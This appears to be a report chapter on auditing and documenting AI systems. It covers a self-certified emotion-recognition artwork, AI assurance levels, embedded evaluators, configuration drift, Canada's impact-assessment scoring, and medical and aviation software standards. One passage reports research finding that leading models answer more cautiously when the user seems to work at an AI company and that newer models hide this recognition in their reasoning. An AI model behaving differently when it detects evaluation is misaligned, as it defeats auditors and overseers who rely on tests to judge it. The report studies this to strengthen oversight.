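*Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, January 2026) is the fullest recent example of a developer taking a high-risk system from documents to a verdict. It describes the self-certification of the software behind RIOT, an art installation in which a webcam films a viewer's face, the software classes the expression as anger, fear, calm or surprise, and the film on the screen changes accordingly. The developers used the Fraunhofer AI Assessment Catalogue, a long questionnaire covering six dimensions of trustworthiness, in which developers first rate the risk in each dimension.

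Autischer and colleagues had tried to certify the original software from its public code, articles and videos. Nobody was developing that software any longer, so they could list its faults but not repair them. This time they rebuilt it to match the published descriptions and tested the reconstruction. It named the right emotion for 54% of the validation images, about twice as often as a random guess would. They considered the documented accuracy acceptable.

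Testing then showed that the reconstruction rated the four emotions as almost equally likely, a problem that the accuracy figure did not show. Software of this kind gives each emotion a probability and picks the emotion with the highest probability, which is called its confidence. Even when the reconstruction was right, its confidence was only about 27%, while a system with no information would give each emotion 25%. Its entropy, a measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread, was 1.38, and the maximum for four options is 1.39.

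The low confidence may partly be a side effect of the training method, which rewarded the right pattern of scores regardless of their size. If so, the software was better at choosing than its percentages suggest, but the percentages would still be useless for deciding, for example, when to ignore an uncertain reading.

The file also had no labels for the age, sex or race of the people in the images, so nobody could check whether the software worked equally well across these groups. Autischer and colleagues added these labels with FairFace, a program that estimates them from faces. They also built a much larger model, added more images and assessed the new version against the catalogue.

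| Measure | Reconstruction | Improved model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 53.88% | 68.19% |
| Confidence | about 27% | 78.7% |
| Entropy | 1.38 | 0.53 |

The improved model passed. Its accuracy was above the 60% minimum. Autischer and colleagues accepted the gap of 3.56 percentage points between women and men and the largest gap between racial groups, which was 7.85 points.

For people aged 70 and over, however, accuracy was 45.61%, compared with more than 68% for younger people. The gap of at least 22 points is nearly three times the largest racial gap, and 45.61% is well below the 60% minimum. The paper nonetheless concludes that gaps were "within acceptable bounds across all tested categories". It says the problem was left alone because no further training images of older people could be found and because older people are not the installation's main audience. The lack of images explains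 why the fault remains but does not justify passing the model. The argument about audience is fair for an artwork, and the paper adds that other uses would require a solution before certification.

Autischer and colleagues count the rise in the model's confidence score to 78.7% as an improvement, but the model was right only 68.19% of the time. If both figures cover the same images, the new version is overconfident by about ten points. Under the accuracy and uncertainty check that Buscemi and colleagues describe, an auditor would at least have to ask about the mismatch.

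This case shows how much discretion a developer has when it judges its own work. The same people built the model, chose which gaps were tolerable and decided that the result for older people didn't count against it. They give no reason for setting the minimum at 60%, and the reconstruction's "acceptable" 54% would have failed that minimum. There is no sign of bad faith, and readers can disagree with the verdict because the developers published the code and the 45.61% figure. A company that published only the certificate would have hidden the problem. An independent auditor might also have passed the model, but would not have been defending their own work.

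This is only one small system, built for an artwork, so it can't show how often self-assessment goes wrong. For lack of time, the assessment covered only reliability and fairness, although other dimensions also carried medium risk. The two models were tested on different sets of images, so the rise in accuracy is only a rough estimate of the improvement. The 27% figure comes from the reconstruction, which may not behave exactly like the software that visitors used. Autischer and colleagues say that their certification differs from an independent one and doesn't establish compliance with the AI Act.

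### How much can an audit rule out?

The conclusions an auditor can justify depend on what the company lets them see. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) distinguish four kinds of information: structural (such as policies and organisation charts), procedural (such as system documentation), operational (such as interviews and incident records) and technical (such as logs and code). An auditor can judge from policies and system documentation whether a safeguard is well designed, but also needs operational and technical information to find out whether it works. Gomez and colleagues say that auditors who can't get the technical information should offer only limited assurance and explain how the missing evidence affects their conclusions.

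Brundage and colleagues turn this idea into a scale of four AI Assurance Levels for companies that build the most capable models. Higher levels require longer audits and deeper access. From level 2 upwards, the documents auditors receive include a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

| Level | Documents and access | Can detect | Can miss | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 | Estimated cost |
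|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Use of several model versions, with safety filters on or off; an overview of safeguards; an organisation chart; written statements from the company | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to bring out; practice that differs from the documents; any deliberate concealment | Possible already | $300,000–$600,000 |
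| 2, moderate | Partial access to the inner workings of key systems; safety cases; samples of training and test logs; decision records; past incidents; interviews across departments | Negligence; selective reporting of good results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 | $1 million or more |
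| 3, high | Full access to all models, training data and relevant staff; continuous monitoring over several years | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; tampered hardware | Perhaps early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Everything at level 3, plus tamper-evident logs throughout, hardware checks, surprise inspections and several independent audit teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in the cryptography | Perhaps late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

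Auditors rely less on the company's own statements at higher audit levels. A level 1 audit typically takes a few weeks, and auditors accept most of these statements at face value. They might report that they found no evidence in three weeks of testing that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack.

At level 2, auditors use the company's documents to save time but base their conclusions mainly on evidence they gather themselves over several months. They rerun some of the company's tests and compare what staff describe with the written policy. They still assume that the parts they sample are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving them. A recruiter might well tell such an auditor about the 30 missing job applications, but the auditor could still miss them if the company had set out to hide them.

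Level 3 auditors can examine anything, so they mainly assume that the monitoring works and that at least one auditor is honest and competent. Level 4 is for cases where the company would cheat if it could. Brundage and colleagues took it from the verification of arms control treaties, and think it might one day support an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China.

They recommend level 1 as a minimum for all the most capable systems, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They warn that their cost figures have "very high uncertainty". The entries for levels 3 and 4 are design goals, since nobody had carried out an audit at either level when they wrote. Even level 1 would not count as an audit under the standards of some other fields.

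Deep access to one released product does not give an auditor the company-wide view that Brundage and colleagues want. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) likewise argues against testing only the final version shortly before release, because some of the worst risks may arise earlier, while a company is using a model internally. Apollo Research has an interest in this conclusion because it has been preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but the argument still holds.

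### Has anyone carried out a level 2 audit?

As of early December 2026, no evaluator appears to have published an audit under the level 2 label. The closest is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), in which the non-profit evaluator METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's, which goes well beyond level 1.

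In other respects the work seems to fall short of level 2. A level 2 audit takes months, and METR published its assessment three weeks after that announcement, although it had also reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports over the previous year. The assessment also addressed only one question, while a level 2 audit covers a company's safety practices more broadly.

The public saw much less than the evaluators. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe which important evidence was missing. Readers therefore have better reason for confidence than if Anthropic had assessed itself, but they have to trust METR for much of the reasoning. Because an assurance level describes what the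 auditor could examine, it doesn't indicate how much of that evidence readers can check.

Evaluators who work inside a company may also lose some independence. The lawyer Lilian Edwards told Krywko that the arrangement invites "cultural capture", and Chiodo warned that auditors who go for drinks with the staff on Fridays will find it hard to criticise them. Both distrusted the right to redact, even though Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had ruled out using it merely to suppress an unfavourable finding.

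More such audits may follow. OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors on 16 November, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access its chief executive had promised. AVERI, an institute that promotes audits of this kind, plans pilot projects, according to Brundage in *The Launch of AVERI*. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that claims about AI safety depend entirely on companies' own evaluations or on assessors they select, and the arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI haven't yet changed that.

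### When the file no longer matches the system

A sound audit can become out of date even if the model doesn't change, because the model's behaviour also depends on the instructions it receives, the filters around it, the tools it can use and the way requests are divided among several models. Brundage and colleagues call changes in these settings configuration drift. Suppose an employer raises the score an applicant needs from 60 to 70. The hiring software would still be version 3.1, and its documentation would still give an error rate of 4.2%, but the software would now reject more qualified people.

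Gomez and colleagues expect the results of tests of a model's abilities to become outdated fastest, because people keep finding new ways around its safeguards. Findings about logging and access controls should stay valid longer, and findings about who has authority to stop a release longer still. A single expiry date for a whole audit report would therefore be too late for some findings and too early for others.

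The simplest way to tie a record to the system it describes is with a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Even a slight change to the file will almost certainly change the code. A company can put the hash of version 3.1 in its test report, and an auditor with a copy of the software can recalculate it and compare. But a hash of the model file doesn't cover settings stored elsewhere, such as the score an applicant needs. It is also of little use to outsiders when the software runs on the company's own servers, because they can't see which file is in use.

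For that situation, Brundage and colleagues suggest statistical signatures at level 2. The auditor records how the audited model typically responds and checks whether the public version responds the same way. The auditor doesn't need access to the company's servers to do this. The result is only a probability, though, and a small change that affects rare cases could go unnoticed.

Tamper-evident logs make it possible to detect changes to a system's recorded history. In a common design, each entry includes a hash of the entry before it, so changing an old entry breaks the link to every later one. A company that controls the whole log could recalculate the links, so it should regularly give the latest hash to someone outside the company. Buscemi and colleagues include such logs among their checks for both human oversight and accountability. But like a signed record, a log reveals only changes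 made after the information was recorded. If the company dropped the 30 job applications before the log began, the error rate would still be wrong even though the log was intact.

In hardware attestation, a chip measures the software it is running and signs the result with a key that is hard to extract, so an auditor can confirm remotely that the approved version is in use. The auditor has to trust the chip, so Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors take some chips apart to look for tampering. Attestation covers only the machines the auditor knows about, and to look for others, auditors need a full account of the company's computing power, which is technically difficult to produce. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried running evaluations in secure areas of Nvidia chips, which protect both the company's model and the evaluators' tests, but only with small systems that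 were not in regular use.

None of these techniques helps if the right version behaves differently during an audit. In August 2026 the non-profit laboratory Transluce reported that leading models adapt to whoever they seem to be talking to. Its researchers gave the models the same tasks and changed only the user's apparent identity. The differences were small on average, but the models tended to give more cautious answers to people who seemed to work at AI companies. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised the user, which gave an auditor some warning. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that the reasoning of newer models no longer shows this. Chiodo would sample a model's behaviour at times when it doesn't appear to recognise a test. Steinhardt is less convinced, because random samples of past use don't help an auditor anticipate new problems.

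## How can the amount of documentation be tied to risk?

An audit that can find more problems needs more records and costs more, so regulators have to decide which systems justify the expense. As risk rises, they can change how many documents the developer writes, how detailed they are, who reviews them, how long the developer keeps them and how much of them the public can read. Each of these can be set separately. For example, hospital triage software might need a very detailed file that few people see, while software that issues parking fines might need a short public one.

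Some of these requirements can rise gradually with risk, and others only in steps. The hiring company's test of 1,000 applications gave an error rate of 4.2%, with a margin of about 1.2 percentage points either way. For a riskier system, a rule could require any smaller margin, such as 0.6 points, which would take about 4,000 applications. The number of reviewers, however, can only rise in whole numbers.

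### One threshold

The simplest rule is a yes-or-no test that determines whether a system needs full documentation or none. The April 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which binds Canadian federal departments, used a test like this to determine which systems it covered. It applied to any system in real use that made an administrative decision about a client, or a related assessment. Systems in test environments were exempt.

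A department can quickly determine whether a system meets the threshold, and outsiders can check the answer. But the requirements for the number of documents, their depth and outside review all take effect at once when a system meets it. If lawmakers set the threshold low, developers have to write full files for harmless software, while a high threshold may leave a fairly dangerous system just below it with no file.

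### Several tiers, worked through with Canada's points

Tiers raise documentation requirements in several smaller steps instead of one jump. The legal scholar Smuha (2025) describes the EU AI Act as having risk categories whose requirements grow stricter as the risk rises. Canada also has tiers, but there a department calculates its own system's tier with a published formula, so anyone can follow how the system was classified.

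The sum comes from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire that departments must complete for every system covered by the directive. It has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points in total. The last column shows invented scores for a hypothetical department building software to decide applications for a heating allowance.

| Part of the questionnaire | Questions | Maximum points | Heating allowance software |
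|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 8 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 9 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 26 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 25 |
| Total | 65 | 169 | 84 |

The department divides the total points by the maximum. Level I (little or no impact) runs from 0% to 25%, Level II (moderate) from 26% to 50%, Level III (high) from 51% to 75%, and Level IV (very high) from 76% to 100%. The heating software's 84 points are 49.7% of 169, which puts it in Level II. If the department then used more sensitive personal data and this added three points, the total would be 87, or 51.5%, which would put the software in Level III.

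Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover what the department is doing about the risks, including whom it consulted, how it checks its data, whether it keeps audit trails and how it protects privacy. If the department earns at least 80% of these points, which means 62 or more, it deducts 15% from its risk score. The deduction lowers the heating software's 87 risk points to about 74, or 43.8%, and returns it to Level II, but if the department earned only 61 points, the software would stay in Level III.

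The deduction can't always lower a system's level, since a system with the maximum of 169 points would still be at 85% after it, well inside Level IV. A department also doesn't get a lower level simply by carrying out the measures required at its level, because only a new questionnaire can change the level.

The next table shows what the levels require. The peer review row follows the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. The other rows follow the government's 2024 draft, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025, according to its *Progress on AI in government*, and the final wording may differ from the draft.

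| Requirement | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts, who write at least two independent reports |
| Notice | Plain-language notice that the system is in use | As Level I | Notice also directs people to the published explanation | As Level III |
| Explanation | Published account of how the system works in general | Also, individual reasons for anyone refused a benefit or service | As Level II | As Level II |
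| Final decision | System may decide alone | System may decide alone | A person decides | A person decides |
| Approval | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head, who runs the department | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

Most of the extra documentation is added at Level II, where an outside expert first reviews the file and refused applicants first get individual reasons. From Level II upwards, the draft, like the 2023 directive, also requires an analysis of how the system affects different groups of people. Departments must publish the expert's review, or a plain-language summary of it, before the system goes into use.

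Moving from Level II to Level III changes the documentation much less, but it can greatly increase the work for staff. If the heating software scores 84 points, it may refuse an applicant by itself, but if it scores 87, a person has to make the final decision. If 200,000 people applied each year and an official spent five minutes on each, these decisions would take nearly 17,000 hours a year, or about ten full-time jobs.

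### What a single score hides

Adding up points lets low scores in one part of the questionnaire offset high scores in another, and data carries more points than impact. A system with the worst possible answers on both impact and type of decision would get 60 points for those answers, or 36% of the total. It would need at least 26 more points from the other parts to rise above Level II. Most systems with such serious effects would probably score those points, but any that didn't would stay in Level II.

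The treatment of missing information is harder to defend. In its guidance, the Secretariat tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. This is cautious for the questions on mitigation, since a department gets no credit for measures it can't describe, but it is incautious for the questions on risk. A department that didn't know how sensitive its data was could score 84 instead of 87, and so be required to have fewer safeguards.

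The Government of Canada's *Generic requirements for Impact Statements*, which cover the environmental effects of projects such as mines and pipelines, call for the depth of analysis to match the expected risk "or uncertainty related to the risk". Greater uncertainty can therefore be a reason for deeper analysis.

The assessment tool has some protection against this problem. Departments complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase, when they know least, and again before the system goes into use, and they publish the second version. The peer reviewer's first job is to check the answers against the available information and confirm the level. If the answers are wrong, the reviewer is supposed to stop until the department has dealt with the errors. But systems that a department scores at Level I, the lowest level, have no peer reviewer, so nobody outside the department has to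 check them.

Scores from different years are also hard to compare. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a tool that helps manage Employment Insurance work place it in Level I with 30 points. The Government of Canada put another Employment Insurance tool, meant to reduce a backlog, in Level II with 27 points. The most likely reason is that the departments used different versions of the questionnaire. A user on GitHub, a site for sharing code, complained that people struggled to match points with percentages and gave the maximum at the time as 126. On that scale, 30 points is 24%, just inside Level I. The maximum must have been below 108 for 27 points to reach Level II.

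The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* describes repeated changes to Canada's questions, requirements and scoring. Revising a scale is sensible when experience shows its faults, but an auditor who reads "30 points" needs to know which version of the scale produced that score.

### A separate rating for each kind of risk

The Fraunhofer AI Assessment Catalogue, which Poretschkin and colleagues wrote and the makers of the RIOT art installation used, avoids the problem of offsetting by never adding the risks together. Its six dimensions are fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. For each one, the developer or assessor begins with a protection requirements analysis, which rates how much damage a malfunction or a breach could do as low, medium or high. These are the criteria for fairness:

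| Rating | When it applies | Examples in the catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| High | The system controls access to essential services, or its decisions have wide effects on personal rights | Visas, school places, automated lending |
| Medium | The output relates to a person but has no significant effect on that person's rights | Tagging friends in photos, speech recognition |
| Low | The system handles no data that reveals traits such as age or religion, and it doesn't affect anybody's options or rights | Predicting machine failures, personalised advertising |

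The last example is debatable, since personalised advertising can affect which people hear about a job.

If a dimension rates low, the developer only has to record and justify the rating. If it rates medium or high, the developer has to document every risk area within it. For each area, this means identifying the risks, setting objectives, choosing criteria for judging whether the system meets those objectives, describing the measures taken and arguing that the measures are enough. Depending on the measure, the evidence is an explanation of a design choice, a test report, a description of a process that people will follow once the system is running, or some combination.

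Suppose a factory's software for predicting machine failures rated above low only for reliability, which has five risk areas, and for safety and security, which has three. Its developer would examine eight of the 19 risk areas and write a short justification for each of the other four dimensions. The hiring software would presumably rate high for fairness, so its maker would have to identify the groups it might treat unfairly. The catalogue lists age as a typical ground for discrimination, so the company would have had to consider applicants over 50 before anyone complained.

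The risk for the reliability dimension can never be rated low. Poretschkin and colleagues reason that if wrong answers did only negligible harm, a program that gave random answers could replace the AI. The other dimensions also mean little unless the system works to some minimum standard.

This method cuts unnecessary work while keeping a serious risk visible, but it requires six judgements where a threshold requires one. Each low rating also ends an inquiry, even if the rating is wrong. The written justification helps because it gives an auditor something to dispute, which a blank section would not.

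The ratings affect what the developer has to examine more than how well the system has to perform. Poretschkin and colleagues set no numerical limits, because a limit that suits one application would be too lax or too strict for another. The hiring company would choose its own limit on the gap between age groups and justify it. Medium and high ratings both lead to the full examination. A high rating may call for special attention, and the assessor weighs any remaining risk against the rating, but how much more evidence a high rating requires is a matter of judgement.

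### The same headings for everyone

A rule can also give every developer the same list and let the detail vary. The Australian government's AI technical standard, written by the Digital Transformation Agency, has 148 criteria, of which 90 are required and 58 recommended, whatever the system's risk. For example, every agency must keep compliance records after shutting its system down. Adversarial testing, in which people try to break the system's defences, is only recommended, even for a system whose failure could cause someone serious harm.

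Agencies must select metrics "appropriate to the AI system", so the number of metrics can vary with risk. An agency could reasonably pick two for a tool that sorts its post and twenty for one that assesses benefit claims.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2026), which oversees privacy in the EU's own institutions, similarly ties human oversight of automated decisions to risk. It wants organisations to define and document the oversight in every case. High-risk uses need more formal and fail-safe arrangements, while lighter ones may be enough for other uses. Each organisation has to work out what that means for its own system.

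If all systems are documented under the same headings, even a system whose risk was rated too low will have a brief entry under each one, and an auditor can see where to ask for more. But a brief entry can look like compliance, as a bare disclaimer under "limitations" does in a model card. Unless the rule sets some standard for how detailed entries must be, an auditor may suspect that an entry is too short but have no grounds for rejecting it.

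The designs also differ in what they vary:

| | Canada's tiers | Fraunhofer's ratings | Australia's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of documents | Rises with the level | Rises with each dimension above low | Same required criteria for all |
| Depth | Explanations become more specific | Developer sets criteria and justifies them | Agency decides what is appropriate |
| Reviewer | Outside experts from Level II, two reports at Level IV | Not set by the rating | Not set by risk |
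| Time records are kept | Not among the duties that vary in the 2024 draft | Not set by the rating | Compliance records kept for all |
| Publication | Questionnaire published for all, expert review from Level II | Not set by the rating | Not set by risk |

None of them requires developers of riskier systems to keep records for longer. This is surprising, because serious harm can take years to discover, and storing old test results is cheap compared with hiring reviewers.

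### Cliff effects

A cliff effect occurs when a tiny difference between two systems leads to very different requirements for them. In Canada, a system with 42 points is in Level I and needs no outside reviewer, while a system with 44 is in Level II and needs at least one. Two departments could therefore build nearly identical software and end up with very different documentation.

Sharp thresholds also reward people for shading their answers. A department with 87 risk points and 61 mitigation points needs only one more mitigation point to avoid Level III, and staff could probably get it by counting a consultation that doesn't quite qualify. They needn't lie, because many of the questions call for judgement, and staff who know where the threshold is will tend to resolve doubts in favour of the lower level. Canadian departments publish their results, so a researcher could look for an unusual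 number of scores just below 25% and 50%, as long as all the scores came from the same version of the scale.

With more tiers, the required documentation would jump less at each boundary, but there would be more boundaries. Suppose two careful teams scoring the same system could differ by five points. With Canada's three boundaries, about 30 of the 169 points on the scale, or 18%, are within five points of a boundary. With ten tiers and nine boundaries, about 90 points would be, or 53%. More systems would then land in the wrong tier, though each mistake would matter less.

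Spreading the duties across levels works better. Canada does this to some extent, since outside review begins at Level II, human decisions at Level III and the second report at Level IV, so no single level triggers every duty. Another remedy is to require more at the lowest level. The 2023 directive required no notice or special approval for Level I systems, whereas the 2024 draft required both a notice and approval by a named senior official. This narrowed the gap between Level I and Level II but added work on systems that probably do little harm. In an earlier review, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat had listed the scoring and the adequacy of measures for low-impact projects as questions for later.

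A regulator could also ask for a second opinion on any system close to a boundary. This would be fairly easy in Canada, where scores show which systems are close. It would be harder under the Fraunhofer method, because a low rating doesn't show how close the developer came to choosing medium.

### Fixed rules or judgement?

Fixed rules create cliffs, but they are predictable. A developer can work out its duties before starting, budget for them and expect a competitor to face the same ones, and a regulator can show that a missing document breaks the rule. An assessor who relies on judgement instead can consider facts that no questionnaire anticipated, such as officials starting to treat the output of a harmless-looking tool as final. But this takes expertise, and two assessors may reach different conclusions.

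The points in Canada's directive determine whether a department needs a peer review, but not how good the system has to be to pass it. According to openparliament.ca, a witness who had worked on the directive told parliament that those putting it into practice had looked for the bar they needed to meet, and that nobody had developed one. The later guide helps a little. It suggests one to three months for a review and calls for reviewers with at least five years' experience or an equivalent mix of education and experience.

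Fixed rules therefore suit yes-or-no requirements, such as whether an outsider reviews the documentation and whether the public can read the result. The level of detail is better left to judgement, provided the developer has to give reasons and someone independent reads them.

Whether a developer can fix an omission later also matters. If a department finds that its heating software should have been rated Level IV, it can still hire a second expert and publish more information. Records of where the training data came from and of individual test results are much harder to recover, so they are worth requiring for every system that makes decisions about people, whatever its initial score.

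## How do medicine, aviation and banking scale documentation with risk?

Regulators of medical devices, aircraft and banks tied documentation requirements to risk long before general AI laws existed. Their schemes differ in what puts a product at a higher risk level and in what its maker must then record. Companies in all of these fields now use machine learning or want to, and some of the rules suit it much better than others.

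### Medical software under IEC 62304

IEC 62304 is the international standard for developing and maintaining medical device software. The International Electrotechnical Commission published it in 2006 and amended it in 2015. A manufacturer puts its software in one of three safety classes, according to the worst harm a software failure could cause. Each higher class requires additional records on top of those required for the class below it.

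| Class | Worst harm from a failure | Main records |
|---|---|---|
| A | No injury | Development plan, requirements, tests of the whole system |
| B | Injury that isn't serious | Also the software's architecture, checks of its individual units, and tests of how the units work together |
| C | Death or serious injury | Also a detailed design for each unit, and a check of that design |

Software counts as Class C until the manufacturer assigns it a class. In Canada's questionnaire, by contrast, departments that can't answer a question about risk choose the lowest score. The manufacturer also has to assume that the software will fail, because while an engineer can estimate how often a valve sticks, nobody has a good way to estimate the probability of an undiscovered programming mistake.

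However, the manufacturer may take account of protection outside the software. A program that controls how fast a pump delivers a painkiller belongs in Class C if too high a rate could kill the patient. If a separate mechanical valve makes a dangerous rate impossible, the manufacturer can justify a lower class and write fewer records. The lower class is right only while the valve works and stays in the design, so an auditor has to check the valve as well as the program.

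### The FDA's two levels

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews many medical devices before they go on sale, has two levels of documentation for device software. *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* (2023) calls for Enhanced documentation if a software failure could create a situation with a probable risk of death or serious injury to a patient, a user or anyone nearby, and Basic documentation otherwise. The word "probable" excludes only purely hypothetical risks, and manufacturers have to consider foreseeable misuse and weak cybersecurity. The guidance isn't binding, but a manufacturer that takes another approach still has to satisfy the law behind it.

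The FDA judges the risk before any safeguards are added, so the painkiller pump would need Enhanced documentation even with the valve. Seven of a submission's ten parts are the same at both levels, including the risk management file, the software requirements and the list of known defects that the manufacturer chose not to fix.

| Part | Basic | Enhanced |
|---|---|---|
| Design specification | Stays in the manufacturer's own file, where the FDA can ask for it | Goes to the FDA, with enough detail to show how the design meets every requirement |
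| Development and maintenance | Summary of plans and procedures | Also the complete plans for controlling versions and maintaining the software |
| Testing | Summary of all tests, with full procedures and results for the whole system | Also full procedures and results for individual units and for units working together |

The Basic level therefore mainly reduces the records a manufacturer must submit, and less often those it must create. The FDA expects the design file to grow along with the software, and warns that a file written long afterwards could raise doubts about whether the manufacturer controls its design process. If a reviewer disagrees with a Basic rating, most of the documents left out of the submission should already exist, so the wrong rating causes some delay but little loss of evidence.

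The FDA illustrates the rule with 27 hypothetical devices. It puts 13 at Basic and 13 at Enhanced, and one, a hip implant, has no software. An AI program that screens photographs of the retina for disease needs Enhanced documentation, because a false result could lead to serious injury. An app that warns people about irregular heart rhythms needs only Basic. Missing a heart condition can also be serious, but the app's maker doesn't intend it to replace ordinary diagnosis, or users to take the absence of a warning as a sign that they are healthy.

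This makes the level depend heavily on how the maker describes the product. Some users will surely assume their heart is fine if the app is silent, regardless of its label. The FDA does tell manufacturers to consider foreseeable misuse, and it describes the examples as simplified, so a real heart app might be assigned a different level.

### What the FDA asks about AI

The FDA asks about AI in the software description, so the questions are the same at both documentation levels. A manufacturer has to explain which data informed the model, where and how it collected the data, what it did about bias, and how it tells people about the model's limitations.

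Enhanced documentation mostly adds records about code, so it gives a reviewer much more evidence about programming mistakes than about failures caused by gaps in the training data. For the retinal program, a unit test could show that the software crops each photograph correctly, but the model could still misdiagnose a correctly cropped photograph because its training data contained few examples of the disease.

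In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance meant to fill this gap, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, with an appendix on validating performance and an example of a model card. A table reproduced in the FDA Law Blog's *AI May Make Your Device More Efficient* (2025) shows that the FDA would fit the AI material into the existing file. For example, the AI risk assessment would go in the risk management file, and information about development data would go in the software description. The FDA intends to finalise the draft during its 2027 financial year, which began in October 2026, according to Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026).

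The FDA already lets manufacturers get approval for changes in advance. In a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and their likely effects. The FDA reviews this plan along with the device, and the manufacturer then needs no new submission for each change the plan covers (Federal Register, 2024).

Suppose the maker of the retinal program expects hospitals to buy a new kind of camera. Its plan could provide for retraining the model on 5,000 photographs from that camera and releasing the new version only if it misses no more disease than the old one, on either camera. A version that passes can go straight to hospitals. If the maker also wants the program to detect a disease the plan doesn't mention, it may have to go back to the FDA. Congress added these plans to the law in December 2022 and let the FDA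 require manufacturers to notify the agency when a device doesn't work as the plan intended.

This is a good solution to the problem that an audit covers only the version the auditor saw. It works best when the developer can specify changes in advance and has a conclusive test of whether each one succeeded.

Generative AI, which produces text or images and can answer the same question in different ways, is harder to handle this way. In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that it says is neither draft nor final guidance. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes the proposed risk rating, which combines a scale of how independently the device acts, from offering information to acting with no supervision, with a scale of how much harm would follow if someone relied on a wrong output.

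The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a generative device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. That would shift much of the documentation from the original file to records of the device in use. Lenz, who advises device makers, notes that the FDA has suggested this approach before but has been reluctant to adopt it.

### Aviation's levels A to E

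Aircraft makers use DO-178C to show that their software is fit to fly. The US standards body RTCA published it in 2011, and American and European regulators accept it as a way of meeting their rules. Before anyone writes the software, engineers assess how the failure of each function would affect the aircraft. They use this assessment to assign the software a level, which determines how many objectives the developer has to meet. An objective is something the developer must show with evidence, such as that the code matches the design.

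| Level | Effect of a failure | Objectives | Needing an independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: usually the loss of the aircraft and many deaths | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people, or a large loss of safety margin | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major: much more work for the crew, or possible injuries | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor: slightly more work for the crew, or some inconvenience | 26 | 2 |
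| E | None | 0 | 0 |

An independent check here means only that the checker didn't produce the work. The checker can be a colleague of the person who did, so the check is less independent than a third-party audit.

Most of the extra records come early. Moving from Level D to Level C adds 36 objectives, while moving from C to A adds only nine. Over those last two steps, however, the number of objectives that need an independent check rises from 5 to 30, and the tests become more demanding. Suppose a line of code sounds a warning if the aircraft is low and its wheels are up:

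- At Level C, the tests have to run every statement. One test, with the aircraft low and the wheels up, is enough for this line.
- At Level B, they also have to make every decision come out both ways, which takes a second test in which the warning stays silent.
- At Level A, they have to show that each condition matters by itself. This takes three tests: low with wheels up, high with wheels up, and low with wheels down.

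Developers also have to trace each requirement to the design, code and tests, and back again. Tracing forwards shows whether they have forgotten a requirement, and tracing backwards exposes code that meets no requirement and might do something unwanted. The FDA expects a similar chain from each hazard to the tests of the safeguards against it.

### Why learned components fit badly

Both tracing and these tests assume that someone wrote down the software's behaviour as rules. A neural network that finds the runway in pictures from an aircraft's camera mostly multiplies and adds numbers, and it performs nearly the same steps for every picture. A single picture could run almost every line of its code, so the developer could meet the Level C coverage test with hardly any evidence that the network recognises a runway in fog.

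Tracing doesn't work either, because the requirement to recognise a wet runway doesn't correspond to any line of code. The network's ability to recognise one is spread over perhaps millions of numbers that it learned from examples, and a reviewer can't find behaviour that nobody asked for by reading them. A developer could still trace the code that runs the network, but that code is the part least likely to be wrong.

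The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been developing a substitute called learning assurance. The developer defines the conditions in which the system will operate, shows that the training and test data cover them, records how it trained the model, and gives evidence that the model performs well on new data. For the runway network, an auditor would look for pictures taken in fog, at night and over snow, and for separate results in each condition. The second edition of EASA's concept paper on machine learning set out this approach in March 2024. It covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them, and leaves more autonomous systems for later.

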